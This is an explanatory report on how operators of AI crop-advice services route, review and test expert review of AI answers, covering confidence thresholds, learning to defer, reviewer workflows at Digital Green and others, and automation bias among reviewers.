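A register lookup would have stopped the Chuzhou app from recommending fomesafen for sesame. It might also have caught the unsuitable crop protection product that ChatGPT suggested for onions, an error described by Ardon Verschoor, an adviser at the Dutch firm Van Iperen, in Future Farming's *Can an AI chatbot give reliable crop advice?* A reviewer is needed when the register lists no approved product for the job, as may happen with broad-leaved weeds in sesame.

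The dose check requires unit conversion. If the label allows one litre per hectare and the farmer sprays 200 litres of water per hectare, a recommendation of 100 millilitres per 16-litre knapsack amounts to 1.25 litres per hectare, and the software should block it. This check requires data on how much water the farmer actually uses.

Li and colleagues measured how much such checks help. They counted a recommendation as compliant only if it broke no rules, such as those on registered ingredients and waiting periods before harvest. In their simulation, 62 per cent of a language model's unaided answers were compliant. Retrieving text passages raised this to 71 per cent, and querying a structured pesticide database raised it to 83 per cent. The full system reached 94 per cent, so about 74 of the 1,240 answers still broke a rule. An automated judge graded the answers, so the exact figures are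 uncertain. Pezego also uses a language model to audit the drafts. Ordinary code that compares the crop, product and dose with the register would be more predictable, provided the system has extracted those three facts correctly.

Quarantine pests are pests that a country tries to keep out or contain, and many countries require growers to report them. Software can match a name to the country's list of these pests but can't confirm that the pest is present. A recommendation should go to a reviewer whenever a listed pest is among the classifier's top three candidates, because a missed outbreak affects other farms too.

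Reports of poisoning should bypass the agronomist's queue. If a farmer writes that a worker is vomiting after spraying, the worker needs a doctor or a poison centre, and the service should give the contact details within seconds.

### Confidence thresholds

Most other routing relies on the system's confidence. Under the common policy that *GLiDE* (2026) describes, the system answers if its confidence in the top answer reaches a threshold and otherwise defers the case. This is selective prediction, and two numbers describe how well it works:

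coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

A classifier that answers 800 of 1,000 photographs and gets 16 of those wrong has a coverage of 80 per cent and a selective risk of 2 per cent. A deferred case can go to a person, but *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also lists a more powerful model and further data collection as options.

Developers can also train a model to decline to answer. For flavescence dorée, a grapevine disease, *Incorporating Uncertainty in Machine Learning Models to Improve Early Detection* describes a method that returns "unclassified" when a leaf could fit several categories.

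A threshold has a stable meaning only if the system is calibrated, meaning that diagnoses given with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the simplest effective correction. Developers divide all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them into shares. With scores of 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 reduces the top share from 84 to 63 per cent but does not change the order of the diseases, so the diagnosis stays the same.

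With a calibrated classifier, the review rule gives the threshold. Ignoring delay and spoiled answers, and assuming that every wrong diagnosis causes the loss L, review pays when:

1 − confidence > cost of the review ÷ (d × L)

If a review costs 50 yuan and corrects half the errors, the classifier should defer to the reviewer below 80 per cent confidence when an error costs 500 yuan, and below 98 per cent when it costs 5,000 yuan. A single threshold for all advice is therefore a poor choice. For the herbicide error that costs 150,000 yuan, and a reviewer who corrects 70 per cent of errors, the threshold would be 99.95 per cent. Confirming such a low error rate would take more than 6,000 test cases without a mistake, so it is simpler to review every recommendation where an error could cost this much.

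### Confidently wrong answers

Sending more photographs to reviewers doesn't remove the errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. *CropCop* (2026) tested a classifier with 120 plant-health labels. With one threshold, it answered 94.88 per cent of the test photographs automatically and was right on 99.81 per cent of those. A stricter threshold cut coverage to 79.80 per cent but raised accuracy only to 99.82 per cent. Out of 10,000 photographs, the stricter threshold would send about 1,500 more to reviewers, of which the classifier would have mislabelled about four, and about 14 errors would still go out automatically.

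These figures come from photographs like those in the training data, and *CropCop* does not propose the thresholds for use in the field, where conditions are harder. *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification* refers in its title to the "limited efficacy" of standard remedies when classifiers move from controlled photographs to field photographs.

Photographs of something the classifier has never seen are a particular problem. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a classifier on healthy apple leaves and four apple leaf diseases, with a balanced accuracy of 93.4 per cent. He then gave it photographs of flowers and measured how often a random flower got a lower confidence than a random apple leaf. With a useful confidence score, this would happen close to 100 per cent of the time, and with guessing, 50 per cent. The paper's table gives 41.5 per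 cent and its text gives 58 per cent, so a confidence threshold would be nearly useless for catching such photographs either way.

This happens because the shares must add up to 1, even when no disease on the list fits. Shah replaced them with a separate yes-or-no score for each label, and the result for flowers rose to 79.4 per cent without any additional data. Further training with unrelated pictures, to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, raised it to 95.2 per cent but reduced balanced accuracy by about one percentage point. Both changes are worth making, but Shah did not test them on a new apple leaf disease, which would look much more like the training data than a flower does.

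A confidence threshold catches some absurd answers. The leaf classifier in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) was right on 771 of 772 validation images, yet it labelled an image of random noise "healthy" with 53.5 per cent probability. Any threshold above 54 per cent would have sent that answer to a reviewer.

Good average performance can also hide failures on rare diseases. Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to decide which labels are plausible for a new case. The system answers if exactly one label is plausible and otherwise sends the case to a reviewer. A 90 per cent guarantee means that the plausible labels include the true one at least 90 per cent of the time, provided that new cases resemble the known ones. But Singh and colleagues point out that a system can meet this target while including the true label for 96 per cent of common cases and under 1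 per cent of rare ones. In their tests on credit, fraud, health and industrial data, setting a separate limit for each class increased the share of rare cases where the true label was included by 61.7 percentage points on average. A crop service should do the same for rare but destructive diseases, although it needs enough confirmed examples of each.

A conversational assistant's reply doesn't come with an overall score, so an operator may have a second model judge the drafts. In Ghana, extension officers made substantive changes to 19 of 135 Pezego drafts. An automated judge flagged 16 of those 19 and two others. These counts imply 96 per cent agreement, although Li and colleagues report 91.9 per cent. Sending officers only the flagged drafts would have cut their queue from 135 to 18 but missed three of the 19 they changed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about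 3 to 40 per cent. Some changes only added local brand names or scouting tips, so it is unclear how many of the 19 drafts were harmful.

Confidence scores also fail to flag questions that were misheard or mistranslated. Fixed triggers catch some of the resulting errors, and auditing a random sample gives the operator a chance of finding the rest.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer takes into account whether the reviewer would do any better than the model, which a confidence threshold ignores. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that the method explicitly models the performance of the fallback decision-maker, usually a human expert.

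Suppose a classifier is 60 per cent sure of a diagnosis from a photograph with mild symptoms, and the available reviewer is right on half of such photographs. A threshold of 70 per cent would send her the case, but learning to defer would not, because her accuracy is lower than the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is 80 per cent sure of a disease that she recognises 95 per cent of the time, only learning to defer would send her the case.

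To train such a system, an operator needs the reviewer's verdicts on many cases with confirmed answers, broken down by crop and disease. The system also has to adapt when reviewers change. A small service can get part of the benefit from a table showing which diseases each reviewer handles well.

### Asking the farmer first

Asking the farmer a question often costs less than a review and is sometimes more useful. In the irrigation case, suppose asking about recent rain and soil type cuts the error rate from 5 to 2 per cent. That would save 15 yuan per answer, more than the 12.50 yuan a reviewer would save, and take the farmer perhaps half a minute.

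Knowing when to ask is difficult. In the test by Dongre and colleagues, the best model, GPT-4o, chose correctly between asking and answering about 63 per cent of the time, and about 65.5 per cent when instructed to reason step by step. A simple statistical classifier trained on such conversations reached about 70 per cent. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but an operator doesn't have to leave the decision to a model. Agronomists can list the facts that each type of advice requires, and the software can ask for whatever is missing. For a herbicide, the list might include the crop, its growth stage, the weeds, the spraying method and the crop that the farmer plans to grow next. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Indian chatbot, Krishi Sathi, that also establishes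 the farmer's intent and context before it searches for an answer.

Unclear photographs call for a similar step. For rice diseases, *Multi-objective Big Bang Big Crunch framework for reliable rice disease* suggests scanning the plant again, consulting an expert or postponing treatment when uncertainty is high. Ideally, software would request a new picture if the first was blurred and a specialist if the disease was unfamiliar. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of medical uses, warns that current methods don't separate these two kinds of uncertainty well enough. Since a second photograph is easy to take, the service can ask for one first and send the case to a specialist if the doubt remains.

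Too many questions will drive some farmers away, possibly to the shop, so each question should be one whose answer could change the advice. Review can still be worthwhile after the farmer has answered well. If the farmer's replies halve the error rate for the whole-field herbicide to 0.5 per cent, they save 750 yuan on average, and a 50-yuan review afterwards saves another 525 yuan.

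## Carrying out the review

Digital Green has published the most detailed account of how specialists review AI crop advice. Its reviewers score and rewrite FarmerChat's answers, mainly to improve later answers, as Singh and colleagues explain in their paper on fine-tuning. An operator who wants to stop a bad answer before the farmer acts on it needs to take further steps, starting with deciding what the reviewer can see.

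### What the reviewer needs to see

| On the screen | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The farmer's own recording or text, next to the translation | A crop, pest or product name that changed on the way |
| Photographs at full size | Small symptoms, and other crops in the field |
| Location and date | Local diseases, the season, the products approved there |
| Crop and growth stage | A spray that comes too early or too late |
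| What the farmer has already applied | A repeated dose, or herbicide injury that looks like disease |
| The passages the system retrieved, with their dates | An outdated source, or a claim without any source |
| The reply in the farmer's language | Mistakes in the outgoing translation |

The screen should have a separate line for units, showing the reviewer the farmer's unit and the conversion the software assumed. In IDEMS's *An Interview with Rikin Gandhi from Digital Green*, Gandhi says that a bigha, a unit of land, varies in size across Bihar. Kenyan farmers often measure in debe and gorogoro, two sizes of tin.

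Software can collect some of the missing facts before a reviewer opens the case. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali assistant that asks for the crop when a treatment request doesn't name one. If the text and the photograph suggest different crops, it asks the farmer which is right. It refers certain high-risk requests, and it deletes any dose unsupported by the retrieved documents, which come from two Bangladeshi research institutes. The interface shows each of these decisions with the evidence for it. This helps the reviewer because somebody has to fill the gap that a deleted dose leaves in the answer.

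### The order of the checks

The reviewer should begin with the checks most likely to make the others unnecessary. She first plays the recording to check whether the system answered the question the farmer asked. She then looks at the photographs and writes down what she thinks is wrong before reading the software's diagnosis, so that it influences her less. If the answer names a product, she checks that it is approved for the crop and won't damage anything else in the field.

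The reviewer can then check the dose, the timing and the waiting period before harvest. After that, she looks for missing warnings and asks whether the farmer can afford the treatment. She edits the wording last, because polishing an answer about the wrong crop would be wasted work.

She can then choose between five verdicts:

- **Approve:** the reply goes out unchanged.
- **Correct:** she rewrites the faulty part, and the farmer gets the new version.
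- **Ask:** the farmer gets a question, and the case returns to her with the reply.
- **Refer:** a plant pathologist, a laboratory or someone who can visit the field takes over.
- **Block:** the farmer learns that the service can't recommend a treatment, and what to avoid in the meantime.

A screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" pushes her towards approving answers that she would rather ask about.

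### A herbicide answer for a field of wheat and mustard

Suppose a farmer in Bihar asks in Hindi what to spray on the broad-leaved weeds in his wheat, and sends a photograph. The app drafts this reply:

> Spray 2,4-D on your wheat 30 to 35 days after sowing. Use 250 grams per bigha, mixed with clean water. Spray on a calm morning.

The recording matches the translation, and 2,4-D is a common herbicide for broad-leaved weeds in wheat. The answer would pass a register lookup for wheat. However, the reviewer sees in the photograph that some of the broad-leaved plants stand in straight rows, which weeds don't do. These plants look like mustard, which farmers in the region often sow together with wheat, and 2,4-D kills mustard too.

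The dose is also doubtful. If the label allows, say, 1 kilogram of the product per hectare, the draft's 250 grams per bigha is correct for a bigha of a quarter of a hectare. But Gandhi says that in some places a bigha is a tenth of an acre, or about 400 square metres. On a plot of that size, 250 grams would be about six times the label dose.

The reviewer phones the farmer, who confirms that he sowed the mustard and wants to harvest it. She looks for a herbicide approved for use on both crops at this stage and, let's say, finds none. She asks whether he can hoe the field instead. He has help for two days, which isn't enough for all of it, so she adapts the advice:

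> Do not spray 2,4-D on this field. It would kill your mustard. Hoe or pull the weeds between the rows, starting where they are thickest. If a neighbour plans to spray 2,4-D, ask him to wait for a calm day, because drift can also damage the mustard.

The prohibition comes first because a farmer listening by phone may not hear the whole message. The message no longer gives a dose, so nobody needs to determine the size of the bigha.

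On Digital Green's five-point scales, the reviewer might give the draft 3 for factual accuracy, 5 for clarity, 5 for tone, 1 for safety and 1 for contextual relevance. The average is 3, a middling score, even though the farmer would have lost his mustard by following the advice. An operator should act on the lowest score rather than the average.

If the draft had already gone out, a second text message might not be enough. Someone should phone the farmer until he answers and ask whether he has sprayed. Singh and colleagues describe no step in which FarmerChat sends a reviewer's correction to the farmer who asked, so their procedure would protect the next farmer with mustard in his wheat but might not protect this one.

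### Digital Green's procedure

Digital Green can't review every FarmerChat answer, so it prioritizes four groups of questions: frequent ones, new or ambiguous ones, those where the model had low confidence, and those that reviewers flagged in earlier rounds. The criteria don't include the damage a wrong answer could cause, so a high-confidence answer to a rare question about herbicides could go unreviewed for a long time. An operator who copies the list should add potential damage as a criterion.

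The review team has four specialists with 5 to 10 years of experience. They are extension officers, agronomists from charities and people who train lead farmers, and all work in Hindi and English. They practise scoring together in workshops before they start, and meet periodically afterwards to keep their standards aligned.

A reviewer scores each answer from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and contextual relevance. She marks the passages that are wrong, incomplete or inappropriate and writes a revised answer with local information, such as approved pesticide formulations or planting dates for Bihar. The revised version becomes a golden answer. If two approaches are legitimate, such as an organic and a chemical treatment, the reviewers record both. In a separate exercise, they choose between two models' answers to the same question and explain why. Their choices and reasons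 helped the developers improve the models' instructions.

To check that reviewers score consistently, two of them independently score 20 per cent of the question-and-answer pairs, sampled across crops and topics. If their scores differ by more than one point on any dimension, a senior agronomist decides the score. Safety scores of 5 and 3 would go to her, for example, but scores of 4 and 3 would not. Another 10 per cent of the queue is made up of answers the team has already scored, to detect reviewers whose standards shift over time. With both checks, a queue of 1,000 items would require nearly 1,200 readings to cover 900 new answers.

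Reviewers also flag and exclude answers that recommend banned pesticides, leave out required safety instructions or contain gender-insensitive content. Excluding an answer keeps it out of the training material but doesn't help a farmer who has already received it, unless the service contacts the farmer.

According to the IDEMS interview, when Digital Green enters a new region, extension agents first put their farmers' questions to the system and report what it gets wrong. Once Digital Green is confident enough in the answers, it gives farmers direct access, and local agronomists then review the resulting questions and answers.

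Photographs add considerably to the agronomists' work. Gandhi says general-purpose image models could classify only about 40 per cent of the pictures, and that agronomists annotate the ones the models can't resolve and check a subset of the rest. In one month, 78 per cent of Ethiopian farmers' queries were images. If the 40 per cent rate applied there, about 47 of every 100 queries would have needed an agronomist to identify what was in the picture. Newer models probably need less help, but Digital Green hasn't published a comparable figure for them.

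### How far the reviewers agreed

Singh and colleagues report that reviewers agreed in over 90 per cent of cases on quantities such as doses and application rates. They say agreement was lower on advice that depends on farming practice, but give no figure. They attribute the difference to legitimate variation between regions and methods. That is plausible, since one good agronomist may prefer hoeing where another prefers a spray before the weeds emerge. But reviewers would also disagree if one of them overlooked the mustard, and the published results don't separate differences of opinion from mistakes.

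High agreement on doses is encouraging but doesn't prove that the doses are right, because two reviewers can rely on the same outdated label. It is also unclear whether "agreement" means identical scores or scores within one point of each other.

The paper does not report how long a review takes, what share of answers the reviewers changed, how many they excluded, or whether the repeated items revealed any drift, all of which another operator would want to know. The number excluded can't be inferred from the totals, because reviewers examined more than 25,000 pairs in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, while the study used 11,966 and covered only Bihar. The other pairs were not necessarily rejected. Without the share of changed answers, readers can't tell whether the four specialists were mostly correcting bad advice or approving good advice.

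### How a correction changes later answers

Digital Green uses corrected answers as training material. A language model splits each answer into separate facts, as in DG-Eval. It then merges facts that mean the same thing and looks for contradictions. Serious contradictions go back to the experts before developers train the model on the result.

The splitting step can lose a condition. Singh and colleagues, for example, split advice on a neem oil treatment for aphids during flowering into four facts: the dose, the time of day, the interval and the growth stage. If the wheat correction became "hoe between the rows" and "the field also contains mustard", a model could learn the first without the second. The reviewer should write the exception as one complete sentence: "Do not spray 2,4-D on wheat that has mustard growing in it." Someone should also read the facts after the split, at least for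 pesticides.

A correction can take effect much sooner with retrieval-augmented generation, because developers change a document instead of retraining the model. Reza and colleagues keep their farming guidance in an external index for this reason. Developers have to remove the old passage when they add the new one, or the assistant may retrieve either.

In the wheat case, the most useful change may be for the app to ask every farmer who wants a herbicide whether anything else grows in the field. This would protect farmers with chickpeas or lentils in their wheat as well as those with mustard. Reviewers therefore need a form that lets them propose changes to the app's questions as well as rewrite its answers.

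### Reviewing the sources instead of the replies

Singh and colleagues grouped similar questions that farmers asked FarmerChat and gave priority to the roughly 20 per cent of question types that made up 70 per cent of the volume. If there were 10,000 questions of 1,000 types, the 200 common types would average 35 questions each, and the other 800 would average fewer than 4. A golden answer for a common type would therefore cover about nine times as many questions as one for a rare type.

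This is the main argument for source review, and it is strong where the same answer suits most of the people who ask. The specialist can spend an hour on one answer instead of a minute on each of 60 replies.

Specialists usually check only part of a large collection. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) describes a Bengali collection that software had condensed into 2,882 passages, each labelled with its source, page and organisation. An automated check compared the passages with the originals. Three agricultural experts then independently checked the technical terms in a sample of 200 and looked for important details lost in condensing, such as a dose or the waiting period before harvest. Sampling was a sensible use of their time, but it covered only 7 per cent of the passages. Even if the experts had found no missing doses in the sample, around 40 passages in the whole collection could still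 have lacked one.

The UW–Madison Data Science Institute describes experts reviewing sources at an earlier stage, when a team was choosing research for a soybean management plan. Four language models screened American studies against six criteria, while experts settled the models' disagreements and checked a 20 per cent sample. Two models then extracted answers to ten questions about managing the crop, and the experts reviewed inconsistencies. Although the screening was accurate, Gemini's Deep Research, a general tool that searches the web and writes a report, produced stronger general recommendations than the whole process. Careful selection of sources may add little to general advice for a crop as well documented as American soybeans, but it probably matters more for local doses and dates in Bihar.

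Source review can't take account of the individual field. A specialist who checked the statement that 2,4-D controls broad-leaved weeds in wheat would rightly approve it. The farmer with mustard asked a common question in common words, so his question would most likely be grouped with those from farmers growing only wheat. IFPRI's *Asking the right questions* similarly notes that extension workers probe what a farmer means, whereas AI systems generally answer the question as worded. Rare questions, many of them about minor crops such as sesame, are another gap.

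### How iShamba and Precision Development proceed

iShamba, a private service in Kenya, advises more than 550,000 farmers by text message, voice and WhatsApp. Ng'ang'a and Grossi (2025), in *Leveraging AI for Inclusive Climate Services in Kenya (and Beyond)*, present a project that used human feedback to improve GPT-5's answers for its users. Reviewers gave marks on four dimensions, and an answer was satisfactory only if it scored 1 or 2 on all of them. The satisfactory share rose from 62 to 83 per cent, and the average accuracy score from 1.53 to 1.95.

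The all-dimensions rule is better than an average, because a complete failure on one dimension is enough to reject an answer. It would have rejected the 2,4-D draft. But a mark of 1 for accuracy still counts as satisfactory, and a half-right herbicide recommendation can be as harmful as a wrong one. The presentation also omits how many answers the reviewers marked and whether the questions used to improve the model were different from those used to test it.

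The same project examined 2,792 text messages from women farmers. Many had fewer than five words or mixed languages, and messages in English tended to get longer and more informative replies. Some women repeated a question because the service had not answered it or had misunderstood it. Repeated questions are therefore an easy way to find cases for review, but Digital Green's four criteria don't include them.

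Ng'ang'a and Grossi also had farmers rate ten AI-written advisories for clarity, accuracy, relevance, usefulness and fit with local conditions. The farmers asked for simpler language and local examples. Farmers are the best judges of whether a message is clear, but a farmer who needs to ask which herbicide to use can't reliably rate the accuracy of the answer.

Precision Development, a non-profit that runs digital advice services, has published a framework for evaluating a whole service. It has three parts:

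| Part | What evaluators examine | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Answers compared with expert-validated reference answers | A language model scores the answers; experts score a subset to check its marks |
| User journey | Whether farmers can find, understand and use the advice | Farmers and extension workers, through observation, surveys and experiments |
| System | Response time, outages, errors, connections to outside data | Technical staff |

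The only fixed step is a rapid assessment at the start. A small group of users tries the tool to identify obstacles, such as a text box they can't find, while experts check the answers for glaring errors. Evaluators move on to larger studies only after the developers have fixed these faults.

Digital Green's specialists rewrite answers, whereas the experts in this framework mainly check whether the language model's marks are reliable. This takes less of their time but produces fewer corrected answers. Reviewing the user journey also reveals faults that no agronomist would see in a text. Shafaqna's *Rethinking how AI farm advisory tools are evaluated*, a summary of an IFPRI post, reports that unclear navigation buttons undermined trust in a service whose advice was technically sound. Precision Development presents its reference answers as a best approximation and recommends a randomised trial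 or similar study before large-scale use. When it published the framework, it was still preparing to test it in practice.

Precision Development also uses people to check messages that farmers haven't asked for. Its PaddyAI system would divide farmers into thousands of groups of a few dozen, instead of dozens of groups of a few thousand, and adapt the messages to each group. Precision Development says its agronomy and service teams continue to oversee what goes out. A bad message would reach about a hundredth as many farmers as before, but there would be about a hundred times as many messages to check. The teams would probably have to review the crop calendars and rules behind the messages, plus a sample of the messages themselves.

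### When a product is withdrawn or a pest becomes resistant

Specialists have to keep rechecking their sources, and pesticide advice goes out of date especially quickly. Collis and colleagues found that selecting, checking and maintaining content continued throughout the AIEP project.

In 2018, for example, India ordered an end to the use of the insecticide phorate from 31 December 2020. A golden answer from 2019 could lawfully recommend phorate granules against stem borers in rice, but by January 2021 a farmer who followed it would be breaking the law.

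The operator should first block the ingredient in every outgoing reply, including under brand names such as Thimet. Staff can then search the source documents, golden answers and stored replies for the ingredient, and a specialist can write replacements. This is much easier if each answer is stored with its ingredients, region, source and date of last review. Digital Green records the source of each machine-generated fact so that staff can find the affected facts when a document changes. Farmers who recently received the old advice also need to hear about the ban, because they may still have the product.

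A fine-tuned model can keep recommending phorate after the documents are corrected, because it was trained on the old advice. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet track how current its knowledge is. They suggest reviewing golden facts periodically and recording versions, and perhaps using fine-tuning for stable principles and retrieval for information that changes quickly.

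Old golden answers also distort tests. If the 2019 answer remains in the test set, an assistant that correctly avoids phorate loses marks, and one that still recommends it gains them. The operator therefore has to update the test set along with the sources and rescore earlier models before comparing them with new ones.

Dates on the screen help only if reviewers know what they refer to. Extension Foundation's *Extension AI* describes a planned hub for ExtensionBot, an American assistant. The hub will show when software last visited a source and when the assistant last took in its content. If there is a gap between the two dates, the assistant may be using an old copy. Reviewers also need the date of the last expert check, because software may have visited a page yesterday that an agronomist last revised ten years ago.

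Resistance is harder to deal with because no official register lists it by district. In north-western India, farmers long relied on the herbicide isoproturon to control *Phalaris minor*, a grass weed in wheat. Resistant populations spread there in the early 1990s, while isoproturon remained effective elsewhere. An answer recommending it could be right in one district and useless in another, even under the same label.

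The first sign of herbicide resistance is usually a message from a farmer saying that the spray didn't work. An assistant may tell him to spray again, which costs money and favours the resistant weeds. The reviewer should ask about the dose, the weather, the size of the weeds and what he sprayed in earlier years, since rain or a late application can also explain the failure. If several farmers in one district report the same failure after spraying correctly, she can send seeds from the surviving weeds for a resistance test. Until the result arrives, she can stop the service from recommending a repeat spray in that district and leave the answer unchanged elsewhere.

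## Testing whether the reviewers catch errors

An approval leaves the same record whether the reviewer checked the label, the photograph and the recording or only glanced at the draft. A service can therefore employ qualified agronomists, give them a good screen and still send out most of its bad answers. Its statistics would not reveal the problem, so the operator has to test the reviewers as well as the software.

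### How review fails unnoticed

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, produces two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls them errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a fungicide for mite damage, and an error of omission by overlooking a missing waiting period because the software raised no warning.

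Reviewers in a hurry are more likely to approve wrong advice, since approving takes one click and correcting may mean rewriting the answer and phoning the farmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

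Errors are also rare. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each answer covers 72 in a six-hour day. If 1 per cent of the drafts are seriously wrong, she sees an average of 0.72 bad ones a day, and none on about half of all days (0.99^72 ≈ 0.48). She could approve everything without reading it and be right 99 per cent of the time. After weeks of good drafts, she also comes to expect another good one, much as Wu, the sesame farmer in Chuzhou, stopped checking after a year of decent answers.

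Sometimes a careful reviewer lacks the information to catch the AI's error. If the photograph of the wheat field in Bihar had not shown the rows of mustard, an attentive agronomist would have approved the 2,4-D as readily as a careless one. More time per answer helps in such cases only if the reviewer uses it to ask the farmer for the missing details.

### Experiments with planted errors

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that planted errors in crop advice and counted how many of them agronomists or plant pathologists caught. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have given specialists deliberately wrong suggestions.

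*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

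| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped considerably, but even the best group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't reliably prevent this either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half got unaltered recommendations and averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. The other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases and averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference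 was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the faulty ones was about 28 points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

Everyone in that trial was offered advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI advice. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy below that level.

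Other studies found less bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online participants on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did a task from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessments were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but no errors were planted in the assessments, so the trial can't show what the doctors would have done with a bad one.

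The direction of the medical results probably carries over to agronomists, because in both tasks a specialist sees a case and a confident machine-written opinion about it. The size of the effect is much less certain. A crop reviewer's job is to look for faults, which may make her more alert than a physician who consults an assistant for help. But 30 or 50 per cent of the suggestions in the experiments were wrong, and a reviewer who meets one bad draft in 100 has less reason to be suspicious. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as verification gets harder. A reviewer can look up a dose in a minute but can't look up what is wrong with a leaf, so she is likely to be better at catching wrong doses than wrong diagnoses.

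### Whether the pair beats the better partner

An operator also needs to know whether a reviewer working with the software does better than the software alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on decisions rather than writing. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If test scores typically spread by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a 5-point difference.

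People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both partners when the humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the contrast with the screen, the kind of participants and the AI's accuracy all kept the same. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

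Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results allowed a comparison with the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). They checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. But the results match the earlier pattern, and the two analyses share almost no studies.

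For crop advice, this suggests choosing reviewers who outperform the software on the questions they receive. In Tanzania, the trained cassava researchers resemble the bird experts because they beat the Nuru app, while the extension officers did worse than the app and resemble the people judging hotel reviews. However, both analyses measure average performance. A reviewer who makes many answers slightly worse but stops the one that would destroy a field's crop lowers the average score but may still be worth having.

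### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also trust the software too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. An agronomist who replaces a correct but unfamiliar recommendation with her usual product makes the same mistake, and her change will be recorded as a successful correction.

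Reviewers may distrust only some kinds of advice. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, investment experts were more willing to accept an AI's advice against investing than its advice to invest, because they thought deciding to invest requires tacit knowledge that a machine cannot use. Reviewers of crop advice might similarly accept "spray" and doubt "don't spray", or the reverse. An operator can check by calculating a separate rejection rate for each kind of advice.

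One of the first large studies of how farm advisers judge AI tools comes from Virginia Tech and the University of Vermont. More than 2,000 crop advisers compared imaginary AI tools that differed in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, data requirements and data ownership. They tended to prefer tools that were easy to use, drew on satellite data and needed little manual input over "ultra-accurate" ones that required collecting extensive data on the farm. They also wanted to edit the recommendations and keep full or shared control of their data. Advisers who worried about privacy or misuse of farmers' data remained deeply sceptical.

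These are stated preferences about tools, so they don't show how often advisers reject good advice, but they do suggest reasons for rejection unrelated to agronomy. A reviewer who dislikes the company's data policy or finds the interface tiresome may distrust sound drafts. The operator should ask for a reason with each rejection and have a second specialist read a sample of both rejected and approved drafts.

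### Control items and the catch rate

The most direct test of a reviewer is the one the medical researchers used. The operator places control items, cases with a known correct verdict, among the real ones and counts what happens to them. Two rates matter:

catch rate = faulty control items that the reviewer stopped ÷ faulty control items shown

false alarm rate = correct control items that she changed for the worse or blocked ÷ correct control items shown

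The operator needs both, because a reviewer who blocks everything has a catch rate of 100 per cent.

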